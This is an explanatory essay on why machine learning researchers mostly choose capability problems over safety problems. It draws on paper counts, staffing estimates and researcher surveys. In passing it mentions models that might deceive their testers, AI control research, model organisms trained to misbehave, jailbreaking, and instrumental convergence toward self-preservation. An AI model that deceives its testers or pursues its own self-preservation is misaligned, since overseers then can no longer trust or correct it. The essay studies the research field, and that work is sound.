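# Why machine learning researchers choose capability problems over safety problems

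## What separates a capability problem from a safety problem, and who chooses between them?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It produced the systems that most people now mean by artificial intelligence (AI), including the large language models behind chatbots, which learn from huge quantities of text. Tens of thousands of researchers at universities and companies work in the field, and each periodically decides what to work on next, which sociologists of science call problem choice. Most choose problems whose solution would make AI systems more capable, though a small but growing number work on making them safer.

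A capability problem is a research problem whose solution makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or with fewer resources. Examples include designing a model that needs less training data, or a new variant of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University considers both probably outside safety research, though it grants that accuracy has some bearing on a system's reliability.

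A safety problem is one whose solution makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because a system pursues goals that nobody intended. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), describes many examples. Two are easy to classify because solving them does not make a system any better at its job. Some researchers look for ways to find and remove dangerous technical information from the text a language model learns from before training begins. Others build anomaly detectors, which flag inputs outside the range a working system can handle, such as a scan from an unfamiliar hospital machine.

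*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides safety problems into four areas: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment (steering what a system does) and systemic safety (reducing hazards in the way people deploy it). Alignment comes up most often in debates about the boundary between safety and capability problems, and it is also the area where that boundary is hardest to draw.

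### Two mixed cases

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a method for training language models on human ratings. After its first round of training, a language model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't consistently answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests. Developers have it write several answers to the same request, and people mark the one they prefer. A second model learns from those marks to predict how a person would rate a new answer. Over many rounds, the developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that the method is useful because, on complex language tasks, people find it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one.

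Raters give lower scores to insults and recipes for poison, and also to wrong sums and code that does not run. Because a single score combines these judgements, training on it makes the model both safer and far more useful. A researcher trying to make models respect human intentions could therefore have written much the same paper as one trying to build a better assistant.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collect the arguments over whether preference training counts as safety work. Those who say it does cite King Midas to argue that a system pursuing a stated objective will push whatever the objective leaves out to extreme values, so getting machines to understand what people really want is a separate problem. They also distinguish what a system can do from how easily anyone can direct it toward a chosen goal. The sceptics reply that people prefer intelligent assistants,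 so the goal of satisfying human preferences has no limit short of building general intelligence. They add that in practice these preferences concern summaries, copy editing and code, which makes the training a kind of business alignment. Ren and colleagues have limited trust in both sets of arguments, because each sounds convincing only when heard without the other.

Interpretability research also mixes capability and safety, but in a different way. It studies the calculations a model uses to turn an input into an output. This could improve safety because watching a model's behaviour may not reveal all its problems. The model might deceive its testers, or discriminate between people in a way that its answers do not show. An accurate account of its internal calculations would help developers predict and steer its behaviour.

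Interpretability research may also help a team that wants a stronger model. If researchers can locate the steps by which a model does arithmetic and see where they go wrong, the team may be able to repair them. If parts of the model contribute nothing to its output, the team may be able to remove them and run the rest with less compute. When a model is trained on human ratings, the training signal itself produces the capability gain, whereas any gain from interpretability depends on what somebody later does with the finding. The possibility of a gain does not show that it is large.

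### Where to draw the line

Researchers also disagree about which harms count. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of research programmes, defines safety narrowly, as technical work that aims to prevent future systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. It excludes misuse, policy and general tests of capability, though it calls much of this work relevant. ETO's wider definition covers research on ensuring that AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. This includes robustness, bias, explainability and monitoring, but not most research on privacy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is the broadest of the three, covering any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI, including misinformation, breaches of privacy, data theft and the concentration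 of power in private hands.

The definitions differ widely in what they count as safety research. A method that stops a credit-scoring model from discriminating by race counts under ETO's definition and Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, but not under the narrow one. A method that keeps people's records from leaking out of a trained model usually counts only under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. Work on making a future system follow its instructions counts under all of them. A definition based on serious harm from accidents, misuse or unintended goals falls between the broad and narrow ones, since it includes misuse but excludes milder reliability failures.

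Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundaries of a discipline affect who reads and works with whom, how research priorities are set and whom governments consult as experts. They think many safety researchers would endorse the wide definition if asked, but apply a narrower one in practice, with catastrophic risks at the centre and social harms at the edge. They propose judging every effort to reduce harm on its merits. There is still a reasonable case for the narrow definition. If the "safety" label covers most of ordinary quality control, a funder can learn little from it about whether anyone is working on the worst outcomes. ETO itself warns that its figures may describe a different body of research from the one that interests readers worried mainly about longer-term dangers. Any count of safety papers therefore depends on the definition behind it. The 2026 classification in *How much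 of ML research is about AI safety* deals with this partly by scoring each safety paper on a seven-point rubric for how centrally it addresses safety.

Ren and colleagues doubt that sorting by topic can work, because capability and safety are entangled. A more capable system makes fewer random mistakes, so capability research can prevent accidents, but such a system can also do more damage in malicious hands. They observe that in ordinary computing, people can easily tell a faster program from a more secure one. In AI the two kinds of progress are easily confused, which allows what they call safetywashing, the presentation of capability gains as safety progress. Scores on many benchmarks presented as safety measures rise with general capability. Ren and colleagues would reserve the term "safety research" for goals that researchers can separate from general capability by measurement.

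That rule would give researchers no credit for safety when their work reduces harm but also increases capability, even though the reduction in harm is real. Ren and colleagues answer that safety research should improve on what normal development would deliver. For problem choice, this seems a good answer. Companies already have a commercial reason to pay for work that makes models both better behaved and more useful, so problems whose solution would do little for a product are more likely to be neglected.

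Alignment researchers mostly do not see capability and alignment research as incompatible. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey of about 125 alignment researchers by AE Studio, a company with its own alignment programme. On a five-point agreement scale, respondents generally disagreed that nobody should do alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities. They also generally disagreed that "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals." When asked to predict the view of their community as a whole, however, they wrongly expected their colleagues to see the two as incompatible.

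Berg and colleagues suggest that alignment researchers see capability research as moving so fast that their own work could hardly speed it up. This is a guess, since the survey did not ask about motives, but it would fit with the finding that over 60 per cent of the same respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. The results also call for some caution because AE Studio recruited nearly all the respondents through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. In the comments under AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, one reader who had abandoned the questionnaire suspected that it mostly reached junior people. The company replied that about 80 per cent of respondents had funding for their work and about 75 per cent had done it for more than a year. Two respondents found the questions about capabilities unclear.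 Everyone in the sample had already chosen alignment, so their answers cannot be used to infer how capability researchers, a much larger group, see the matter.

### How the field works

Researchers in most sciences publish in journals, but AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, as the announcement of the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* explains. Smaller workshops on particular subjects run alongside them. The best-known conferences are NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations. Authors submit a paper by a fixed deadline, other researchers review it, and the organisers accept or reject it. ICML (2026) received 24,661 submissions to its main track and accepted 6,552, about 27 per cent. More than 20,000 people attended in person, up from 2,429 in 2017. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the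 Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, just under a quarter.

A venue is any conference, conference track or journal that reviews and publishes research. One conference can contain several venues. In 2026, NeurIPS has separate calls for its main track, for evaluations and datasets, and for position papers, and authors cannot move a paper between them after submitting it. Journals accept papers all year round but play a smaller role than conferences, although NeurIPS (2026) includes 88 journal papers in its programme.

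Submissions to NeurIPS 2026 were due on 6 May, and authors learned the outcome on 24 September. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027* (Huang, Mairal and colleagues) gives the next ICML deadline as 22 January, so a team with a rejected paper has about four months to revise and resubmit it. In the meantime, authors commonly post a preprint, a public version that no reviewer has yet approved, and others in the field read that. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the research cycle has shrunk, often to less than seven months, so work can be out of date by the time its authors present it, and one rejection can leave a paper no longer novel enough for the next submission.

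Chen and colleagues calculate that AI faculty now average more than 4.5 papers a year each, double the figure of a decade ago and over twice the rate in other parts of computer science. They divide papers by professors, so some of the rise may reflect larger groups of students rather than harder work by each person. The ICML organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme.

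Besides an answer to their question, authors seek credit, which is recognition from other researchers in the form of citations, acceptances, prizes and reputation. Credit leads to jobs and funding. To persuade reviewers that a method works, authors often report its result on a benchmark, a shared task with a dataset and a score for comparing methods.

### Who makes the choice

A paper's first author is often a doctoral student, who may not have chosen its subject alone. The supervisor usually holds the grant that pays the student, controls the computing budget and knows which topics the group is equipped to handle. In *Research Methodology*, a general guide for young scientists from 2006, the student settles the topic in consultation with the supervisor, who often proposes it. The guide is not about machine learning, but this arrangement is common in computer science departments. Supervisors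 in turn answer to funders, who decide which subjects to invite proposals on and which proposals to pay for, and who give the money for a stated purpose.

In a company, managers set a team's goals and divide up the computing power, so a researcher with a different idea has to persuade them or pursue it in whatever time is left. Senior researchers have more freedom in both companies and universities, though a professor with a dozen students to support cannot change direction quickly.

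A student who works on image recognition may never have weighed it against a safety problem. The research group may already have had the data, and the grant may have been for that application, so the student chose only which method to try. In that case, the student's opinions explain little of why they work on image recognition.

Several explanations could account for the pattern across the field, and more than one may be true. Researchers may believe, perhaps with good reason, that capability problems matter more or that safety problems are premature. They may choose the problems that earn them the most credit. They may think safety problems are more likely to leave them with nothing to publish, or that they would lose too much by leaving an established line of work. Progress on capability may be easier to measure, and so easier to show to a reviewer. Or employers may largely determine the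 choice through the jobs, salaries and computing power they offer.

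## How much machine learning research is about safety?

About one in twelve papers accepted by leading machine learning conferences in 2026 was about safety, up from one in three hundred in 2019. Both figures come from the 2026 classification that scored safety papers on a seven-point rubric. It covers all 55,794 papers that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), ICML and NeurIPS have accepted since 2019, except those at NeurIPS 2026.

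A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted every paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The classes were AI safety, defined as misalignment and the safety of the most advanced systems; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, in the safety class. The rest include papers on fairness and on models' false statements, so they are not all capability research.

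| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

More than nine in ten of the safety papers date from 2024 or later. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of papers the conferences accepted each year rose by 5,630, and safety papers made up 643 of that increase, about 11 per cent. The number of papers on other subjects rose by 77 per cent over the same period, so safety's share grew without other subjects shrinking. The totals don't show whether the people who wrote the new safety papers had left a capability topic or had just entered the field.

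The papers from NeurIPS 2026, which opens on 6 December (NeurIPS, 2026), could change the last row of the table, though probably not by much. If the conference accepts as many papers as it did in 2025, and only 6.1 per cent of them are about safety, the average for 2025, safety's share for the whole of 2026 will still be above 7.5 per cent.

A language model that reads only abstracts will misclassify some papers, and because the safety category is so small, even a low error rate matters. If the model had wrongly classified 1% of the other papers as safety papers, those mistakes would make up more than 500 of the 2,328. The rate must have been lower for the early years, at least, because the model classified only nine of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety papers. Even if all nine were mistakes, that would be only about a third of 1%. The rate may be higher for recent papers, because more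 of them concern language models and use safety terms in passing. The team has published its rubric and the model's reasoning on each paper, so anyone can check individual decisions.

### Which safety problems researchers work on

Interpretability is the largest of the 17 subfields, with 657 papers over the whole period. Alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour towards what people intend, has 457. Adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to mislead a model) has 298, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses, has 286. There are 199 papers on safeguards and 164 on scalable oversight, the supervision of systems on tasks that people can't easily check. The other eleven subfields have 267 papers combined.

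Interpretability and alignment training, the two largest subfields, make up 48 per cent of the safety papers. They are also the subfields where safety and capability are hardest to separate. Without them, safety's share of all papers since 2019 would be 2.2 per cent instead of 4.2. Leaving them out entirely would be too strict, but a reader who doubts that preference training is safety work would have reason to put the share well below 4.2 per cent.

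Some of the subjects most closely tied to worries about catastrophe hardly appear at these conferences. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goal-directed systems are and how they would reason, has 27 papers. Control, the study of how to use a system safely even if it is working against its users, has nine. Five papers are on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior. Part of the reason for the low counts may be that much safety research appears only in workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts.

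The mix of topics within safety research has also changed. Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Tests for dangerous capabilities, work on scheming and deception, and monitoring have all grown from almost nothing.

### Who writes the new safety papers

The team tested whether the growth came from organisations that exist to do safety research. It searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names on its own list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was a real affiliation or acknowledgement, or only a passing mention.

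In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve had one, or 16 per cent. The team could not find another 45 papers because their titles had changed. The number of papers with a link grew thirtyfold, while the number without one rose from four to 804. The team estimates that its search missed about 10 per cent of affiliations. Correcting for that would still leave more than 80 per cent of the 2026 papers without a link, although a longer list of organisations would presumably have found more links.

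The large AI companies do not account for the growth either. Across all years, Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three companies contributed to at most about a tenth of the total. Google DeepMind led 42 papers, slightly fewer than MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers (48), and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal (46). This ranking is unreliable, however, because the team credited papers to non-profit bodies more readily than to companies. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next most frequent, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten.

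Most of the new safety papers come from researchers with no visible tie to the safety organisations, so hiring by those organisations can't explain the rise by itself. Either something drew people elsewhere in machine learning towards safety problems, or some of them began to describe work they would have done anyway as safety research. The classification can't distinguish between these explanations because it relies on abstracts, which authors write themselves.

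### How the share changes with the definition and the papers

*The state of global AI research*, an older and much larger study by ETO, puts safety at about 2 per cent of some 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022, compared with 32 per cent for computer vision and 15 per cent for robotics. Safety articles increased by 315 per cent over the period and AI articles as a whole by 121 per cent, so safety's share nearly doubled. ETO counts work on bias and reliability as safety research, and as one would expect, its figure is higher than the 0.7 per cent that a narrow definition gives for the three conferences from 2019 to 2022.

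The news site Semafor reported, from the same Georgetown data, that 5 per cent of the 172,621 papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021 were on safety, compared with 1 per cent of papers by Chinese authors. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, and nobody knows whether safety is more or less common among them.

Safety's share is much higher among papers about generative AI, which produces text or images. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 such papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Using a language model, they classified 1,178 of the papers, about 12 per cent, as research on safety and reliability. They divided papers with authors from several institutions proportionally among those institutions.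 By that measure, safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'.

These figures exceed the conference share because Strauss and colleagues count policy research and anything that makes a model more reliable, and because they leave out the large part of machine learning that doesn't involve generative models. Their comparison is still evidence against the idea that companies publish only on capability. The share also depends on which harms are counted. In their search, papers on areas they consider high-risk, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, made up 4 per cent of the companies' output and 6 per cent of the universities'. Only six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with ways models might influence people's behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion.

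Counting by keyword gives an even higher figure. *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026), an anonymous post on PIRA Blog, found some sign of safety, alignment or jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) in 17.6 per cent of a set of posters from that conference. That is about double the share in the language model's classification, which is similar at all three conferences. A personal blog is weak evidence, but one would expect keywords to give a higher figure, since a paper can mention jailbreaks without being mainly about safety.

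The estimate also depends on which conferences are included. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on 69,290 papers from ten venues between 2020 and 2025, only 59 per cent of them from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Another 14,605 came from conferences on natural language processing, which are likely to include a good deal of research on the safety of language models.

The estimated share of safety research therefore depends heavily on the definition and the set of papers used. The rise in that share is more certain, because ETO's broad definition and the narrower conference classification both show it, in very different sets of papers.

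### What paper counts leave out

Companies publish only some of their research, and what they publish may not resemble the rest. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) tried to estimate the safety share of three companies' research from their websites, using 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A language model classified each item by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then fitted a curve for each company and found safety's share rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

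The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, but it may not be real. A commenter on the analysis pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not searched. Finke agreed and said a second version would have to include those posts. The margins of error for the three companies also overlapped, or nearly did.

Another reader objected that companies rarely publish research that would improve their best models, so any count of their papers overstates the share that is about safety. Finke had assumed that successful results would come out after about six months, but the reader replied that they mostly do not. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of natural science, which lowers its safety share. Some safety research may be missing too, since safety researchers at Google DeepMind had told Finke that they found it hard to get resources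 or permission to publish. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that public output had fallen at many institutions between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

Counting papers also treats them all as equal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities in that study, though only Google DeepMind publishes more papers than the universities do. The chairs of an interpretability workshop at ICML 2026 received more than twice as many submissions as at the previous workshop seven months earlier, and a noticeable share looked like careless AI-generated text. The conference classification has no score for how much a paper would reduce the risk of catastrophe, because the team found that language models judged this poorly and people sometimes judged it inconsistently.

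Counting people instead of papers avoids some of these problems, but the estimates are rough. One from September 2025 is that the equivalent of about 600 people work full-time on technical safety and 500 on policy, governance and other non-technical work, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022. It adds up the staff at a list of organisations, counting 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

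Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four companies, or 3.4 per cent of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. Around 200 of them worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The two estimates for OpenAI are only six months apart but differ by a factor of 13. Recruitment is unlikely to explain the gap, and the two estimates probably use different definitions of "safety staff".

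A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that the 2025 estimate counts people at organisations that call themselves safety organisations, rather than people who work on safety. The list included ten technical staff from the center, but the researcher put the number at about 18. The conference papers support the objection, since most safety papers in 2026 had no link to such an organisation. A member of a Cambridge institute complained that the list overcounted, because it included 25 people from the institute and perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks in question.

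*AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), by a contractor who compiled a census of safety organisations for MATS that spring, describes similar counting problems. One funder held senior positions at four organisations, so adding up their staff would have counted him four times. Contractors did not appear at all. Some groups spend only 10 to 25 per cent of their effort on AI, so the compiler has to decide what fraction of each employee to count.

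None of these figures measures computing power. A safety paper can come from one student's month of work on a few borrowed processors or from a large experiment on a company's best model. Safety's share of computing power could therefore be well above or below its share of papers.

Safety still accounts for only about 8 per cent of recent machine learning conference papers, or perhaps twice that on a loose definition. But its share at the main conferences has grown more than fivefold since 2023, mostly through the work of researchers outside the safety organisations. Long-standing features of research, such as competition for credit or the difficulty of changing field, could explain why the share is low, but they cannot explain the rise unless they changed at around that time.

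## Do researchers avoid safety because they think it matters less?

The simplest explanation for the low safety share is that most researchers think capability problems matter more. Opinion surveys can test this, but they often mix three judgements: that a problem is important, that people could make progress on it now, and that the respondent should personally work on it. A researcher can easily accept the first without the other two, just as someone can want the country to have more nurses without training as one.

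### Importance and the value of working on a problem now

The most detailed evidence comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, wrote to every author it could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading venues, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and offered them $50 to take part. It received 2,778 responses, from 15 per cent of the working addresses, and asked most questions of only a random subset of the sample.

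In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 70 per cent of 1,329 respondents wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more than it already does, while 8 per cent wanted less priority for it. AI Impacts defined this research as aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. In earlier rounds of the survey, the share wanting more was 49 per cent (2016) and 68 per cent (2022).

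AI Impacts also showed respondents the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the King Midas argument, that a highly capable system would do exactly what people asked for rather than what they wanted. About 54 per cent thought the argument pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, while 14 per cent thought it was unimportant or not a real problem.

Their answers were much less positive when AI Impacts asked how valuable it was to work on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI. About 31 per cent said it was more valuable, 39 per cent as valuable and 30 per cent less valuable. Most (57 per cent) also thought it was harder than other problems, and 13 per cent thought it was easier.

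Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, gave a reason for separating the two judgements in a 1986 talk, *You and Your Research*. He argued that a problem is important only if somebody has a reasonable attack on it, meaning a method with a fair chance of making progress, however large its consequences. His examples were time travel, teleportation and antigravity. Any of them would change the world, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them because nobody knew where to begin. By this test, a researcher could accept all of Russell's argument and still sensibly work on something else.

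Hamming's criterion is good advice for one person choosing a project, but it works less well for a whole field. Somebody usually has to spend years on a problem before others can see how to approach it, and that work never starts if everyone waits for someone else to do it.

Some safety problems probably pass the test already. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to score areas of AI reliability and security research out of five for importance and for tractability. Monitoring AI agents and testing models' hacking abilities both scored above four on each scale. The specialists generally preferred practical evaluation and monitoring to theoretical work. Specialists may be too hopeful about their own areas, but the scores suggest that "no reasonable attack" describes some parts of safety research much better than others.

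### What researchers worry about most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from University College London (UCL), seems to show much less concern. The team invited 99,516 researchers who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020, and analysed 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 respondents wrote an answer. Only 3.4 per cent of these answers concerned existential risk, meaning a catastrophe caused by advanced AI from which humanity cannot recover. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6 per cent, followed by incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and job losses (7.1).

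The 3 per cent figure doesn't measure how many researchers think safety matters, because each could name only one worry. Someone who takes extinction seriously may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, also warns in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure is incomplete, because a larger group, 4.0 per cent, worried about alignment or control.

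Safety researchers also work on malicious use and on the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers, which another 3.8 per cent named. These four categories total almost 22 per cent. The true figure may be a little lower, because the UCL team could put one answer in several categories.

AI Impacts had instead asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide how uncertain and varied their views are. The criticism is fair, but their own question shows only which worry ranks first, not how seriously researchers take the others. A researcher could answer "5 per cent" to AI Impacts and "misinformation" to UCL without contradiction.

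Researchers seem to neglect the harms they worry about most, as well as the distant ones that many of them doubt. In the AI Impacts survey, 86 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any of the other ten scenarios listed. The UCL respondents put disinformation among the top three harms on a similar list. Yet misinformation was one of several high-risk areas that together made up only a small part of the generative AI papers Strauss and colleagues counted.

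### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Researchers may dismiss safety because they have never come across the case for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this with a survey of 111 people, about a tenth of those invited. Most invitations went to NeurIPS authors, and about 9 per cent of respondents were safety researchers. The questions were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

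| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |
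| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

Very few respondents were hostile to safety research. At least a fifth must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that others exaggerate them.

Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of safety research. For example, 63 per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks overstated. Field therefore suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

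The correlations are too weak to support much of this. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, so it accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The strongest correlation between familiarity and any of the beliefs was −0.30, or 9 per cent of the variation. Part of the correlation could come from the safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and were more worried than the rest. Worry may also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

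Field also ran a small experiment. Each respondent read one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that served as a baseline. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they read the arguments.

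### The case for the present allocation

Sceptics can know the arguments well and still have good reasons, such as timing, to work on something else. The combined forecasts in the 2023 survey gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Anyone who expects decades of change, perhaps towards systems of a different design, may doubt that safety methods for current models will still work. Views about AGI seem to affect concern. Among the UCL respondents, 5 per cent of those who thought AGI inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not.

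This argument is weaker now than it was in 2023. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of companies developing the most advanced AI signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. It says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If that is right, current models may closely resemble the systems that worry people. Waiting for the final design would also delay safety methods, because researchers need time to develop and test them before anyone can rely on them.

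Others argue that present harms should come first. O'Donovan and colleagues want researchers and policymakers to concentrate on risks that already concern the public, rather than speculate about future ones. Present harms are easier to study, and researchers can check whether a remedy works. The usual reply is that even a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe deserves attention. But this disagreement is mostly about which harms to work on. Someone who thinks discrimination matters more than extinction has a reason to study discrimination, but no particular reason to make image recognition more accurate.

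A more direct reason to do capability research is that it has benefits. In the UCL survey, 87 per cent of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. Respondents were especially hopeful about education and work. A cheaper or more accurate model could help many people, and accuracy can itself prevent accidents. Some sceptics also fear that poor safety research would do harm by lending authority to bad regulation.

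Even if capability research does more good in total than safety research, the next researcher may do more good in safety. Tens of thousands of people already work on capability problems, and companies have commercial reasons to pay for the results, so one more person probably adds less there than in a neglected area. But a specialist in computer vision may be far better at vision than at alignment, and could reasonably leave safety to someone better suited to it. The benefit of switching to safety depends on the person, so the third judgement doesn't follow from the first two.

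Nobody knows what share of research should go to safety. The respondents who wanted safety to have more priority in 2023 meant more than it had at the time. Safety's share of conference papers has grown more than fivefold since, so some of them may now think it gets enough priority.

### Misjudging colleagues

Researchers may also misjudge what their colleagues believe. Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold one view but think most of the others hold a different one. A student might think safety problems are worthwhile but expect supervisors and reviewers to find them eccentric, and so choose something more conventional. If enough students do this, the resulting shortage of safety papers makes the mistaken impression look correct.

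Julian Michael and colleagues measured this kind of error in 2022 among researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with language. The 327 participants gave their own opinions and predicted how everyone else would answer. They greatly overestimated how many colleagues believed that benchmarks are useful or that scaling (building larger models with more data and computing power) could solve practical problems, and they underestimated support for interdisciplinary research.

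A young researcher with these misconceptions would feel more pressure to chase benchmark scores than the field's real opinions justify, but would not necessarily misjudge its opinions on safety. Grace and colleagues report that 36 per cent of the participants agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, so concerned researchers were a large minority. The clearest sign of pluralistic ignorance about safety comes from AE Studio's survey, in which alignment researchers wrongly expected their colleagues to see capability and alignment research as incompatible.

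Public statements can correct such mistakes. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said one reason he signed *Pacing the Frontier* was that it helps establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Knowledge is common when people have it and know that others have it too.

### How much belief can explain

All these surveys have low response rates, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. The UCL team reports a rate of 7.6 per cent, counting everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the UCL survey's rate at 4 per cent, which matches the number of responses in the final analysis. Selection can have a large effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a median probability of about 50 per cent for extinction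 or severe disempowerment, ten times the figure for AI researchers on a similar question.

A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that unconcerned researchers had never opened the AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the subject also gave the same median estimate of the risk, 5 per cent. This makes it unlikely that strongly worried respondents account for the result, though people could still have declined to take part for other reasons connected with their opinions.

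Response bias alone can't explain the gap between what researchers believe and what they work on. Even if every author who ignored the 2023 survey thought alignment less valuable to work on than other problems, the 31 per cent of respondents who thought it more valuable would still be between 4 and 5 per cent of all the authors AI Impacts reached. That year, only 1.5 per cent of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR were about safety of any kind. Shares of people and shares of papers are not strictly comparable, but the gap would be several times wider under much less extreme assumptions about the authors who didn't respond.

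Most researchers probably never consider moving to safety because they don't believe it matters more than their own work. About 69 per cent of the respondents saw alignment as no more valuable to work on than other problems. That belief explains much less about the other 31 per cent. Hamming saw a similar mismatch at Bell Labs between what people thought was important and what they worked on. He asked chemists there what the important problems in their field were, and later which important problems they were working on, and the answers did not match.

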